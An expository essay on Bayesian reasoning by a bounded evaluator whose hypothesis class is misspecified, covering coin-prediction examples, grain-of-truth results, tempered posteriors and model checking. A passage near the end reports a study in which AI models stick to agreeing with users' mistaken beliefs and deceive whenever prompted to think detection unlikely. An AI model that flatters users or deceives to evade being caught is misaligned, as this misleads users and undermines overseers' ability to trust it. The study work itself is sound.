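# How a bounded evaluator should reason about outputs beyond its own hypothesis class

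## The evaluator, the source and the hypothesis class

A bounded evaluator is a person or program that must form a belief or reach a verdict with limited knowledge and computing power. It evaluates a source, which may be another person, a program, a physical process, or an AI model stronger than the evaluator. The source produces outputs, such as coin flips, forecasts, proofs or advice. Textbook treatments of learning usually assume that the evaluator starts with a set of possible descriptions of the source and that one of them is correct. This assumption generally fails when the evaluator is small and the source is complicated, and the evaluator then has to reason about outputs that none of its descriptions accounts for. Statisticians, game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

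### A predictor of coin flips

The difficulty arises even for a simple evaluator that watches a sequence of coin flips and states a probability for heads before each one. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, θ. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis, meaning a description that gives every possible sequence a probability. Together, these values form the evaluator's hypothesis class. Its prior, which is how it distributes probability over the class before seeing any flips, is uniform.

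After N flips with h heads, Bayes's rule multiplies the weight on each θ by the probability that θ gave to those flips, which is θ^h × (1−θ)^(N−h). Averaging θ with the new weights gives the probability of heads on the next flip:

(h + 1) / (N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips and 8/12 after 7 heads in 10 flips. That is slightly less than the observed frequency of 0.7, and the difference shrinks as the number of flips grows.

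If the source is a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the problem is realizable, meaning that the true process is in the class, and the rule settles on 0.7. If the source is a machine that prints heads, tails, heads, tails forever, the class is misspecified, because no fixed bias describes the machine. The rule drifts to 1/2, the closest hypothesis in the class, so the evaluator treats the machine as a fair coin even though its outputs are easy to predict. With some other sources, the forecasts never settle. For example, a machine might print 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, doubling the length of each run. After 31 outputs the rule gives heads a probability of 22/33, and the next 32 outputs are tails. After 63 outputs it gives heads a probability of 22/65, and the next 64 are heads.

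### Why the class leaves something out

Three arguments, which differ in strength, show why a bounded evaluator cannot make its hypothesis class big enough to avoid these problems.

The source might print any of uncountably many infinite sequences of heads and tails, but a prior can give positive probability to only countably many hypotheses, since at most ten can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. If the evaluator instead treats all sequences of the same length as equally likely, it learns nothing, because heads and tails remain equally probable after any history. To learn from some sources, it therefore has to give lower probability to the sequences that others would print.

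Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, finds the same lesson in Bayesian philosophy, where the prior expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances, and in machine learning, where theorists call it "no free lunch". But in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms are still justified relative to a model that the user supplies. Laplace's rule, for example, is a good method relative to the class of fixed biases, though no theorem shows that it is good relative to every class.

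A natural retreat is to cover only processes that a computer program could generate. There are countably many programs, so a weighted mixture of all computable processes exists, and its forecasts converge to the truth whenever the source is one of them. But no program can compute this mixture, and in an argument published in 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can replace it. In Sterkenburg's short version, a program calculates a given computable predictor's probabilities for heads and tails before each flip, then prints an outcome to which the predictor gives at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never converges on it. Run against Laplace's rule, with ties going to tails, this program behaves as the plain alternating machine, printing tails, heads, tails, heads without end.

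The second argument is that the evaluator doesn't have enough storage to model its world in full, because it is part of that world. A complete model would have to include every detail of the evaluator, and therefore the model itself. The self-model alone would be as big as the whole evaluator, leaving no room for anything else. "An agent can't fit inside its own head", as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant put it in *Embedded World-Models*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

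*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this hypothesis. The environment is a computation of unlimited size in which every cell follows the same local rule. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell on an infinite grid turns black or white depending on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite region of the environment, and the environment runs it. However much capacity the agent gains, the environment has more. Much of this conclusion follows directly from pairing a finite agent with an infinite world.

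Limited storage is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a short law can describe a large world. MIRI grants that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and starting conditions, though it might be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. An evaluator also needs to model only the source, which may be much simpler than the evaluator, just as a laptop can easily simulate a pocket calculator. But more storage doesn't help when the source reacts to the evaluator. MIRI gives the example of mapping a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and then build so as to prove it wrong, so no map of any size can be accurate.

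The third argument, which matters most here, is about computation. To update on an output, the evaluator needs the probability that each hypothesis in its class gave to that output, and it must compute these probabilities with its own resources. So it cannot use any hypothesis that takes more computation to run than it has available. If the source uses more computation than that on each output, and the calculation has no shortcut, then no usable hypothesis matches the source. Researchers call this irreflexivity, because the evaluator's own reasoning is among the things that take too much computation to include. Therefore, if a source has a perfect model of the evaluator, the evaluator cannot have a perfect model of the source, since that would contain a perfect model of the evaluator too.

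Putnam's recipe shows that a source needs to be only slightly better equipped than the evaluator to stay outside the evaluator's hypothesis class forever. A source that knows the evaluator's program can print the less expected outcome each time by running that program once and making one comparison.

A good objection to the argument from computational difficulty is that learning does not always require running the hypotheses. Suppose someone labels networks with whole numbers, and an observer knows that the label is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the smallest number of colours needed to give linked points different colours. Both take a great deal of computation for large networks. But a ring of five points is enough to tell the two rules apart, since the first labels it 2 and the second labels it 3. On this view, learning is hard because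 the whole class is rich, not because its members are hard to compute.

The objection is right about the example, but such examples are contrived, because somebody had to know beforehand that the answer was one of two rules. A class broad enough to need no prior knowledge of the world is rarely learnable if its members take too much computation to evaluate. It is therefore hard to imagine a class that people can write down in practice, that an evaluator can feasibly learn from, and that contains an exact description of the real world. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a proof, and it may be wrong for a narrow, well-understood source. Even in the example, an observer who has identified the right rule for labelling networks still cannot predict the label of a large network.

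### What a grain of truth buys

Game theorists say that a prior has a grain of truth when it gives the true process positive probability, however small. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when opinions merge. If every event with positive probability under the true process also has positive probability under the evaluator's overall belief, a condition known as absolute continuity, then with probability one the evaluator's forecasts of the entire future converge to the true ones. A grain of truth is enough to meet this condition. For example, if the evaluator puts a weight of one in a million on the true process, its overall belief gives every event at least a millionth of the true probability. The source need not be stable or repetitive. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging.

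The coin predictor shows how demanding full merging is. Its prior covers a continuum of biases, so each exact bias has probability zero. If the coin's bias is 0.7, the long-run frequency of heads will be exactly 0.7 with probability one, but the evaluator gives that outcome probability zero however many flips it sees. Its probability for the next flip still converges to the true one. Convergence on the next output alone is called weak merging, and it would be enough for most evaluators. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) connects weak merging with the one-step-ahead prediction at the centre of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

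A grain of truth, meaning some prior probability on the true hypothesis, is hardest to get when the source is also modelling the evaluator. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, if each gives the others' actual strategies some prior probability and responds optimally to its own beliefs. But the optimal response to a class of strategies may lie outside that class, and then the other players have no hypothesis for it. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains its own optimal responses.

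In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) illustrate the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their example starts with a class of strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", one for each t, including the one that never defects first. The optimal response to any prior over this class is also in the class. This is no longer true if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. They remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

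They solve this with a reflective oracle, which a program can query about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with probability greater than p. Such queries would normally allow a paradox: a program could find out which output it is more likely to give and then give the other. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. For the program just described, it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the random answer. The class of environments that programs with access to the oracle can generate includes every computable environment, the Bayesian mixture over the class, and environments containing agents that use the mixture. Agents of equal power can therefore assign one another positive probability.

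Good prediction still does not guarantee good action. An agent may believe that any departure from its habits brings permanent disaster, and so never test the belief. Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which agents pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act on it for a while, and pick again. They show that these agents converge to near-equilibrium play in unknown environments. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. They point out that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to it.

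Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the construction to agents that treat themselves as part of what they predict. Each hypothesis of these embedded Bayesian agents is a whole universe, covering the agent's future actions as well as its observations. An agent can then use what it learns about itself as evidence about similar agents. Its predictions converge if it has a grain of truth, and the construction provides one for a class that includes all computable universes.

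None of this helps an evaluator with small, fixed resources. The 2016 oracle is only limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers, but an evaluator that must stop after a minute can't tell how close its current guess is. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues are incomputable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth. It is an open question how gracefully performance would then degrade. Both constructions also require all the agents to consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real players, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The results also concern agents on an equal footing, whereas here the source can compute things the evaluator cannot.

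### Four ways an output can be out of reach

People use "beyond the evaluator's hypotheses" for several different situations, and each calls for a different response.

An output may simply have low probability. The coin predictor gives twenty heads in a row a probability of 1/21. It gives any particular sequence with ten heads and ten tails a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, because so many sequences share that count. The mixed sequence's much lower probability doesn't indicate that anything is wrong, and updating works normally in both cases.

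Bayes's rule breaks down when a finite observation has probability zero under every hypothesis in the class. If the coin lands on its edge, for example, the rule requires dividing by zero. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, says that a predictor in this position would "go into a coma". If only some of the hypotheses had excluded the outcome, they would be eliminated and the predictor could continue with the rest. The alternating machine never causes this division by zero, because the coin predictor gives every finite stretch of the machine's output a positive probability, even though it gives the complete, infinite sequence probability zero.

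An evaluator may also be able to describe a process but not compute it. Imagine a source whose Nth output is heads whenever digit number 10^N of π is even. The rule takes one line to state, but no existing computer could apply it beyond the first few dozen outputs. An evaluator might suspect the right rule and still be unable to tell how well the rule fits, because it cannot compute the rule's predictions. MIRI calls this kind of ignorance about the consequences of one's own beliefs "logical uncertainty". The evaluator may still have partial knowledge of a process it cannot fully predict. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that works with credal sets (sets of probability distributions) instead of a single distribution, tries to use that knowledge.

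More computing power would help with π, but some describable beliefs are beyond any computer. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies an evaluator whose language can express arithmetic, as scientific hypotheses require. If every truth of arithmetic must have probability one, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. A formula that defined them would also define arithmetical truth, as the set of arithmetical sentences with probability one, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can. Mercier and colleagues also build a weaker system, based on provability instead of truth, whose probabilities a formula can define but no program can compute. A richer language lets the evaluator state more hypotheses, but it also makes the probabilities harder to compute or even define.

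Finally, the evaluator may lack the terms to express the process. The coin predictor's only term is a bias, θ, and no value of θ means "the opposite of the last flip". More computing time would not help, because the predictor would need a new term to express that hypothesis. Human evaluators have the same problem when an explanation depends on concepts they lack. Writers on advanced AI use the term "strong uncontainability" for cases where people could not see why a strategy works even after being shown it.

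A process the evaluator cannot express need not produce outputs that surprise it. The coin predictor gives each of the alternating machine's outputs a probability close to 1/2, so it never sees an output it had ruled out. It keeps updating and becomes steadily more confident that the coin is fair.

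## What Bayesian updating concludes when every hypothesis is false

The coin predictor cannot learn from Bayes's rule that the alternating machine is not a fair coin, because the rule only moves probability among the members of the hypothesis class, and the total always stays at one. Whatever the source prints, some hypothesis in the class must end up with the most probability.

### Why the closest hypothesis wins

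Take two hypotheses, A and B, that give an output x the probabilities A(x) and B(x). Each new output multiplies the odds of A against B by A(x)/B(x), so it adds log(A(x)/B(x)) to the log odds. If the outputs are independent draws from a true distribution P, the law of large numbers makes the average addition converge to its expected value under P. Putting P(x) into both ratios splits this value in two:

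E[log(A(x)/B(x))] = E[log(P(x)/B(x))] − E[log(P(x)/A(x))] = KL(P, B) − KL(P, A)

The log-loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. KL(P, A), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra log-loss from predicting with A instead of P when P generates the data. After n outputs, the odds between two hypotheses have changed by a factor of roughly e^(n × the difference in their divergences), so the odds eventually favor the hypothesis closer to P by an enormous factor, even if it is only slightly closer.

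Suppose the class contains only the biases 1/4 and 3/4, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The divergence from the true distribution is 0.274 for 1/4 and 0.054 for 3/4. With equal priors, after 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds in favor of 3/4 are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion to one, even though 3/4 is false.

P cancels out of the comparison, so the evaluator can find the closest hypothesis by adding up log-losses without knowing P. But for the same reason, the posterior, the evaluator's distribution over the class after updating, doesn't measure how far that hypothesis is from the truth. The evaluator needs a separate test of fit to measure that.

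The "closest" hypothesis is not always the one nearest in value. Suppose the class contains only 1/2 and 0.999, and the coin lands heads 89% of the time. The posterior moves to 1/2, even though 0.999 is much nearer to 0.89. Each tail gives 0.999 a log-loss of 6.9, against 0.69 for 1/2, and tails are just common enough to make the average loss of 0.999 higher. More generally, log-loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to an output approaches zero, so removing one outlier, or slightly changing how a model treats extreme values, can lead to very different conclusions (Jewson 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*).

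### Alternation, doubling runs and two wrong coins

The alternating machine's outputs are not independent, but the coin predictor's class accounts only for the numbers of heads and tails. The average log-loss of a bias θ on this machine is −½ log θ − ½ log(1 − θ), which is lowest at θ = 1/2. The posterior is centred on 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.05 after 100 outputs and 0.005 after 10,000. But the forecasts don't improve, and their log-loss stays at about one bit per output, the same as for stating 1/2 every time.

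For the machine that doubles the length of each run, no hypothesis stays closest, because the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. At the end of a run of 512 tails, the predictor gives tails a probability close to 2/3, and its posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.015. The forecast returns to 1/2 only after 341 heads in the next run. The predictor therefore favours the wrong side for about the first third of every long run, even though its posterior keeps getting narrower.

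An evaluator with only two hypotheses can fail even on a fair coin. If the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 1/4 and 3/4, they are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so an evaluator that starts with even odds ends up with odds of 3^(heads − tails) for 3/4. The average change in log odds is zero, but the difference between heads and tails is a random walk whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips. In about 62% of runs of 100 flips, the two counts differ by at least six, which gives odds of at least 729 to 1 for one of two equally wrong hypotheses. With 10,000 flips, this happens in about 96% of runs. The walk also keeps returning to zero, so the evaluator repeatedly switches from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

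The evaluator starts with equal weights on 1/4 and 3/4, so its forecast for heads is 1/2, which is the true probability. Updating then moves the forecast to about 0.25 or 0.75.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) analyses the same fair-coin situation with hypothesised biases of 0.2 and 0.8. It mentions a conjecture that this effect explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident. The example also shows that misspecification slows learning when one hypothesis is better. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 0.8 is the closer hypothesis, but about one run in ten still fails to favour it after 50 flips. This would almost never happen if the true bias were 0.8. Adding every bias between 0.2 and 0.8 to the hypothesis class fixes the fair-coin case, because the class then includes 1/2.

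### The theorems and their conditions

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. If the class contains the truth, the carrier is the true value alone. Otherwise it may have several members, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over them. The class containing only the biases 1/4 and 3/4 behaves this way on a fair coin. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for convergence to a single point and found that exponential models, including the coin of unknown bias, are well behaved under mild assumptions.

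Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to classes too rich for a fixed number of parameters to describe, such as all smooth curves. They assume that the outputs are independent draws from one distribution and that some member of the class, P*, has the smallest divergence from it, which must be finite. Apart from a technical bound on likelihood ratios, the theorem has two main conditions. They involve a distance ε_n that shrinks to zero as the number of outputs n grows, but slowly enough that nε_n² still grows without limit:

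- Prior mass: the prior gives hypotheses very close to P* a total probability of at least e^(−Lnε_n²), for some constant L.
- Entropy: around P*, at most e^(nε_n²) sets of a suitable kind are enough to cover the rival hypotheses at each distance greater than ε_n.

The total posterior probability of hypotheses further from P* than a constant multiple of ε_n then goes to zero. The prior-mass condition ensures that the evaluator starts with enough probability on the good hypotheses. The entropy condition limits the number of distinct bad ones, since with enough of them some will fit the data well by luck. One consequence is that a Bayesian who fits a curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the true curve.

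The posterior may not concentrate near the closest hypothesis even when the prior puts some probability there. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples. It also proves that, given such prior probability, a convex set of hypotheses (one that contains every mixture of its members) loses all its posterior probability if every member's divergence exceeds the minimum by some fixed margin. Convexity matters because bad hypotheses can average out to a good forecast, as 1/4 and 3/4 chances of heads do for a fair coin.

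These results assume independent outputs, so they do not cover the alternating machine or the doubling runs. Ramamoorthi and colleagues refer readers to a 2009 paper by Shalizi for dependent data. They also take a first step towards covering sources whose distribution changes over time.

### Why more data does not help

The smallest divergence between the hypothesis class and the source does not depend on how many outputs the evaluator sees. More data weaken the influence of the prior, but as Jewson observes, they generally do not reduce the effect of a wrong model. They only make the evaluator more certain about which wrong hypothesis is closest to the source.

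That certainty is unreliable. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the hypothesis class is reasonably smooth and contains the truth, the interval also contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated large samples, a share called the interval's coverage. In 2012, Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the posterior of a smooth misspecified model still approaches a normal distribution, but its credible intervals no longer have the right coverage.

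The reason is that, in a misspecified model, the posterior's variance usually differs from the variance of the best-fitting parameter across samples. The posterior's variance is about 1/(nH), where H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per output at the closest hypothesis. The best-fitting parameter has variance V/(nH²), where V is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope for a single output. The two agree when V equals H, as it does in a correct model. With several parameters, H and V become matrices and the second formula becomes H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n, called the sandwich variance because V sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

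If a machine flips a fair coin but prints each result twice, the coin predictor treats every output as new evidence, although half of them are copies. H is 4 and V is 8, so the true variance is double the posterior's, and the 95% interval contains 1/2 in only about 83% of long runs. If the machine prints each result ten times, coverage falls to about 46%. More outputs shrink both variances at the same rate, so they don't bring coverage back to 95%.

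Misspecification can also make an interval too wide. The alternating machine's share of heads hardly varies, and the predictor's interval always contains 1/2. But even an interval with perfect coverage would only locate the closest hypothesis, because the machine has no true bias to estimate.

### A regression that easy data points ruin

In these examples, Bayes's rule at least finds the closest hypothesis when there is only one. Grünwald and van Ommen built a simple regression problem in which the rule fails to find it for a long time, even though the best hypothesis is in the class and has substantial prior probability.

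The task is to predict a number Y from up to 50 input variables. Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. The hypothesis class consists of linear models that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50, all with constant noise variance. In the control version, the noise variance is in fact constant. In the misspecified version, a fair coin decides whether each data point is ordinary, with twice the noise variance of the control version, or "easy", with every input and Y exactly zero. Both versions have the same overall noise variance and the same closest hypothesis, which uses four inputs and has the correct coefficients and the correct average noise variance.

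The easy points look harmless because they lie exactly on the function the evaluator is supposed to learn. In the control version, Bayesian updating did very well. With the easy points, it put most of its probability on models with far too many inputs, and for roughly the first 100 points its squared error was about three times the best achievable. It also overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but later when the class allowed 100 inputs than when it allowed 50. This suggests that it might never recover with unlimited inputs, though the experiment cannot prove it.

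The cause is easier to see in a version with a single input and polynomial curves. The true curve is flat at zero, and half the points sit at the origin. Many wiggly curves pass close to the origin, so a mixture of them can forecast the points there very sharply. The curves are wrong elsewhere, but they save more log-loss at the origin than they add elsewhere. The posterior stays spread over many bad curves because their mixture has lower log-loss than the best single hypothesis. Such a result is almost impossible under the evaluator's prior, so it could serve as a warning.

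Bayesian updating therefore does not fail here when judged by log-loss. It fails for someone who wants to recover the curve, or to get a small squared error, and who assumes that low log-loss guarantees these. That assumption holds for each hypothesis in the class but not for mixtures of them.

Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that a failure of this kind can be permanent. In their classification problem, which has infinitely many hypotheses, the posterior always keeps most of its weight on bad hypotheses, though the particular ones keep changing. That problem is more artificial than the regression. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data maliciously, and they do not settle whether real data cause the same failure. The effect persists when the easy points vary slightly instead of being exactly zero, but it is smaller. Several standard methods for choosing between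 models, including forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

### Learning more slowly

Their repair makes each data point count for less. Ordinary updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis assigned to the data. To get a tempered posterior, the evaluator first raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives ordinary updating, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged whatever the data.

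The difficulty is choosing η. Picking the rate whose averaged forecasts have the lowest log-loss doesn't work, because mixtures of bad hypotheses do well on that measure. For each rate on a grid, the SafeBayes algorithm instead goes through the data in sequence, computes each hypothesis's log-loss on the next point, and only then averages, using the tempered posterior's weights. It chooses the rate with the lowest total loss.

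If the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 have equal weights, their averaged forecast for a flip is 1/2, which has a log-loss of 0.69. Scored separately, the two hypotheses have an average loss of 0.84. Separate scoring therefore leaves out the benefit of spreading the posterior over hypotheses whose errors cancel out.

In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes set the learning rate to about 0.4, and its curve was close to the true function, which was flat. In the main experiments it did far better than ordinary Bayes on the misspecified data and slightly worse on the control data. Grünwald had earlier proved that a version of SafeBayes finds the closest hypothesis, provided there is a bound on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ. The regression models do not satisfy this condition.

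Raising likelihoods to a power looks like an arbitrary change to the laws of probability. Jewson reviews an alternative reading of Bayes's rule, due chiefly to Bissiri and colleagues, that makes it less so. On this reading the posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

E_q[−log p(data | θ)] + KL(q, prior)

The first term is the average log-loss of the hypotheses on the data, weighted by q, and the second penalises departures from the prior. For anyone who accepts these two measures, the posterior is the best compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior, even if no hypothesis is true. Multiplying the first term by η gives the tempered posterior, and replacing log-loss with another loss gives a Gibbs posterior.

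Tempering corrects some of the errors in the coin examples but not others. It turns Laplace's rule into (ηh + 1)/(ηN + 2), which counts each flip as a fraction η of a flip. For the machine that prints every result twice, η = 1/2 is exactly right and restores the 95% coverage. For the alternating machine, the forecast still approaches 1/2 at every positive rate, and with the doubling runs, it still gives the wrong side a probability near 2/3 at the end of each long run. For the two wrong coins, a rate of 0.4 reduces odds of 729 to 1 to about 14 to 1, but a typical run of 10,000 flips still produces odds above a trillion to one, so a fixed rate only delays the false certainty.

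*On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) proves that tempered posteriors also approach a normal distribution under misspecification, assuming they gather around the same closest hypothesis as the ordinary posterior. In such cases the learning rate changes the evaluator's confidence but not its eventual answer. Sometimes no single rate gives the right confidence. For example, an evaluator that watches both an ordinary coin and the machine that prints everything twice needs a rate of 1 for the coin and 1/2 for the machine. Some methods Jewson reviews instead adjust the whole shape of the posterior to match the sandwich variance.

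Changing the loss can change which hypothesis comes out best. If the candidate biases are 1/2 and 0.999 and the coin lands heads 89% of the time, squared error favours 0.999, while log-loss favours 1/2. An evaluator that knows what its forecasts are for can therefore choose a loss that suits that purpose. It must also calibrate the scale of the loss separately, because doubling the loss makes the posterior more confident without changing the favoured hypothesis.

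These methods can correct overconfidence, and in the regression they also helped the evaluator reach a good hypothesis much sooner, but that hypothesis was already in its class. Changing the learning rate or loss function can't lead the coin predictor to "the opposite of the last flip", because its class doesn't contain that hypothesis.

### When beliefs determine the evidence

So far, the source's outputs have not depended on what the evaluator believes. But an evaluator that acts on its beliefs, for example by deciding which claims to check, also influences what it observes next. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies an agent that repeatedly takes an action, observes the consequence and updates by Bayes's rule on a class that may be misspecified. The agent's actions determine the data, and therefore which hypothesis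 is closest, while the actions depend on which hypothesis the agent believes.

An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if always taking it produces data for which the best-fitting hypothesis makes that same action look best. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI models that learn from users' approval. The paper's simplest agent can either agree with a user's mistaken belief or correct it. The agent assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction wins it with probability 1 − θ, so no hypothesis in its class allows users to usually approve of both.

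Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and concludes that θ is 0.6. It infers that correction would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects sees 80% approval and keeps correcting. Both habits are equilibria, although correcting is clearly better. The agreeing agent's forecasts match everything it observes, so a test of fit on its own data would not reveal the error. It would have to try correction to discover it. In this example, correcting more than a quarter of the time would be enough to make it favor correction, but an agent that acts only on its current belief has no reason to do so.

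If users approve of both actions less than half the time, the agent never settles on one, because whichever action it takes does badly and its hypothesis class implies that the other does well. If users approve of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time, only correction can persist. An agent with a correct model would settle on correction whenever users approved of it more often than agreement.

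Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on models from six families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT, by showing each model its ten most recent actions and rewards. The models reliably corrected users only where the theory predicted it, and switched most often when both rewards were rare. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence that the models hold the assumed beliefs, because a model that repeated rewarded actions and abandoned unrewarded ones would also switch most often when rewards were rare.

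In another of their examples, the agent sees plenty of contrary evidence. It can act honestly for a payoff of 10, or deceive for 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it, so deception is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. The true chance is 0.9, but the agent's class contains only values up to 0.1. However often it is caught, its closest hypothesis is still 0.1, so it calculates an expected payoff of 80 for deception when the true value is −80. Here a test of fit would reveal the error quickly, but Bayesian updating alone never will.

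In the matching experiment, system prompts gave the models optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about the risk of being caught. Models with the optimistic prompt deceived almost every time, even as that risk approached certainty. Because the assumptions came from the prompts, the result shows that an instruction can outweigh a record of failures, but not whether training alone produces such fixed beliefs.

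## Detecting that no hypothesis fits

After 20 outputs of the alternating machine, the coin predictor's posterior is the same as after any other 20 flips with ten heads. The posterior always adds up to one, so it leaves out the total probability that the class assigned to the data, the only number that depends on how well the class as a whole fits. If every bias had assigned the data a millionth of the probability, the posterior would be the same. It shows only which biases are "less bad" than the others, as Kruschke (2013) puts it in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*.

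Keeping that total would not be enough, because every sequence with ten heads gets the same one, including those a fair coin produces. The evaluator also needs to compare the real data with other data its class would produce, or compare its class with a rival forecaster on the same data.

An evaluator that only updates its posterior has no reason to suspect that none of its hypotheses fits. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point to Joseph Doob's proof that, under mild conditions, the posterior converges to the truth with probability one. But that probability is calculated under the evaluator's own prior. If the truth is outside its hypothesis class, the evaluator still expects to find it and assigns probability zero to the data on which it will fail.

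### Simulating from the fitted class

A posterior predictive check asks whether the fitted class could plausibly have produced the data. The evaluator chooses a statistic T, such as the number of switches between heads and tails, and then:

1. draws a bias θ from its posterior;
2. simulates a new data set of the same size using that θ;
3. calculates T for the simulated data;
4. repeats this many times and finds the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

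This share is the posterior predictive p-value. If large values of T indicate a poor fit, a very small p-value means the real data would be surprising if the fitted class were right.

The 20 alternating flips contain 19 switches. The simulated sets average about nine, and only about 1 in 730,000 has 19, so this check detects the machine. If T is instead the number of heads, about 56% of simulations have at least as many as the real data, so the check finds nothing wrong. A check on heads could hardly ever find a problem, because the posterior has already adapted to that number. Even after 20 heads in a row, about 51% of simulations also consist of 20 heads.

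Passing a check is evidence for a hypothesis class only if the check would probably have failed had the class been wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a check a severe test. Some statisticians complain that posterior predictive checks have too little power because they use the same data to fit the class and to test it.

Gelman and Shalizi give an example from Gelman's research on American elections. In the first model, some states could lean more Republican than others, but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that the effect varied by state. A second model, which allowed for this, showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states, such as Mississippi, than in rich ones, such as Connecticut. The researchers never calculated the probability that either model was true.

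### Whether checking is Bayesian

Gelman and Shalizi call this "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". In their account, a statistician uses Bayes's rule to work out a model's consequences and then tries to refute the model, much as Karl Popper thought scientists should treat theories. They are already sure the model is false and want to know how it fails. They think they can say that it fails without having a replacement. For example, by 1900 physicists could see from the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Mayo (2016), in *Gelman at the PSA*, regards the position as "a kind of error statistical Bayesianism".

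Kruschke agrees that checking matters but objects to rejecting a model without an alternative to compare it with, because the result depends too much on the choice of test statistic T. He generated 50 data points from a gently curved line with a few outliers and fitted a straight line to them. A statistic designed to measure the curvature gave a p-value of 0.116, too large to reject the straight line, although the curve was visible in a graph. He then fitted the correct curved model and searched for ways the data departed from it. A statistic based on an odd pattern in the outliers gave a p-value of 0.032, small enough by the usual standard to reject the model that had generated the data.

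He recommends adding the suspected pattern to the model and estimating its size by Bayes's rule. When he did this for the curvature, the estimate was clearly above zero. He suggests that noticing the pattern may also be Bayesian, if human perception works by weighing a stock of familiar patterns against what the eye receives.

A reader of Gelman's blog similarly argued that nobody can call a model inappropriate without at least informally giving it a low probability. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, Gelman granted that model checking might usefully be viewed as approximate Bayesian inference, but said he was not doing that. His practical reason for avoiding probabilities of whole models was that making a vague prior ten times wider can greatly change a model's probability relative to others, even though it may barely change any estimate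 within the model.

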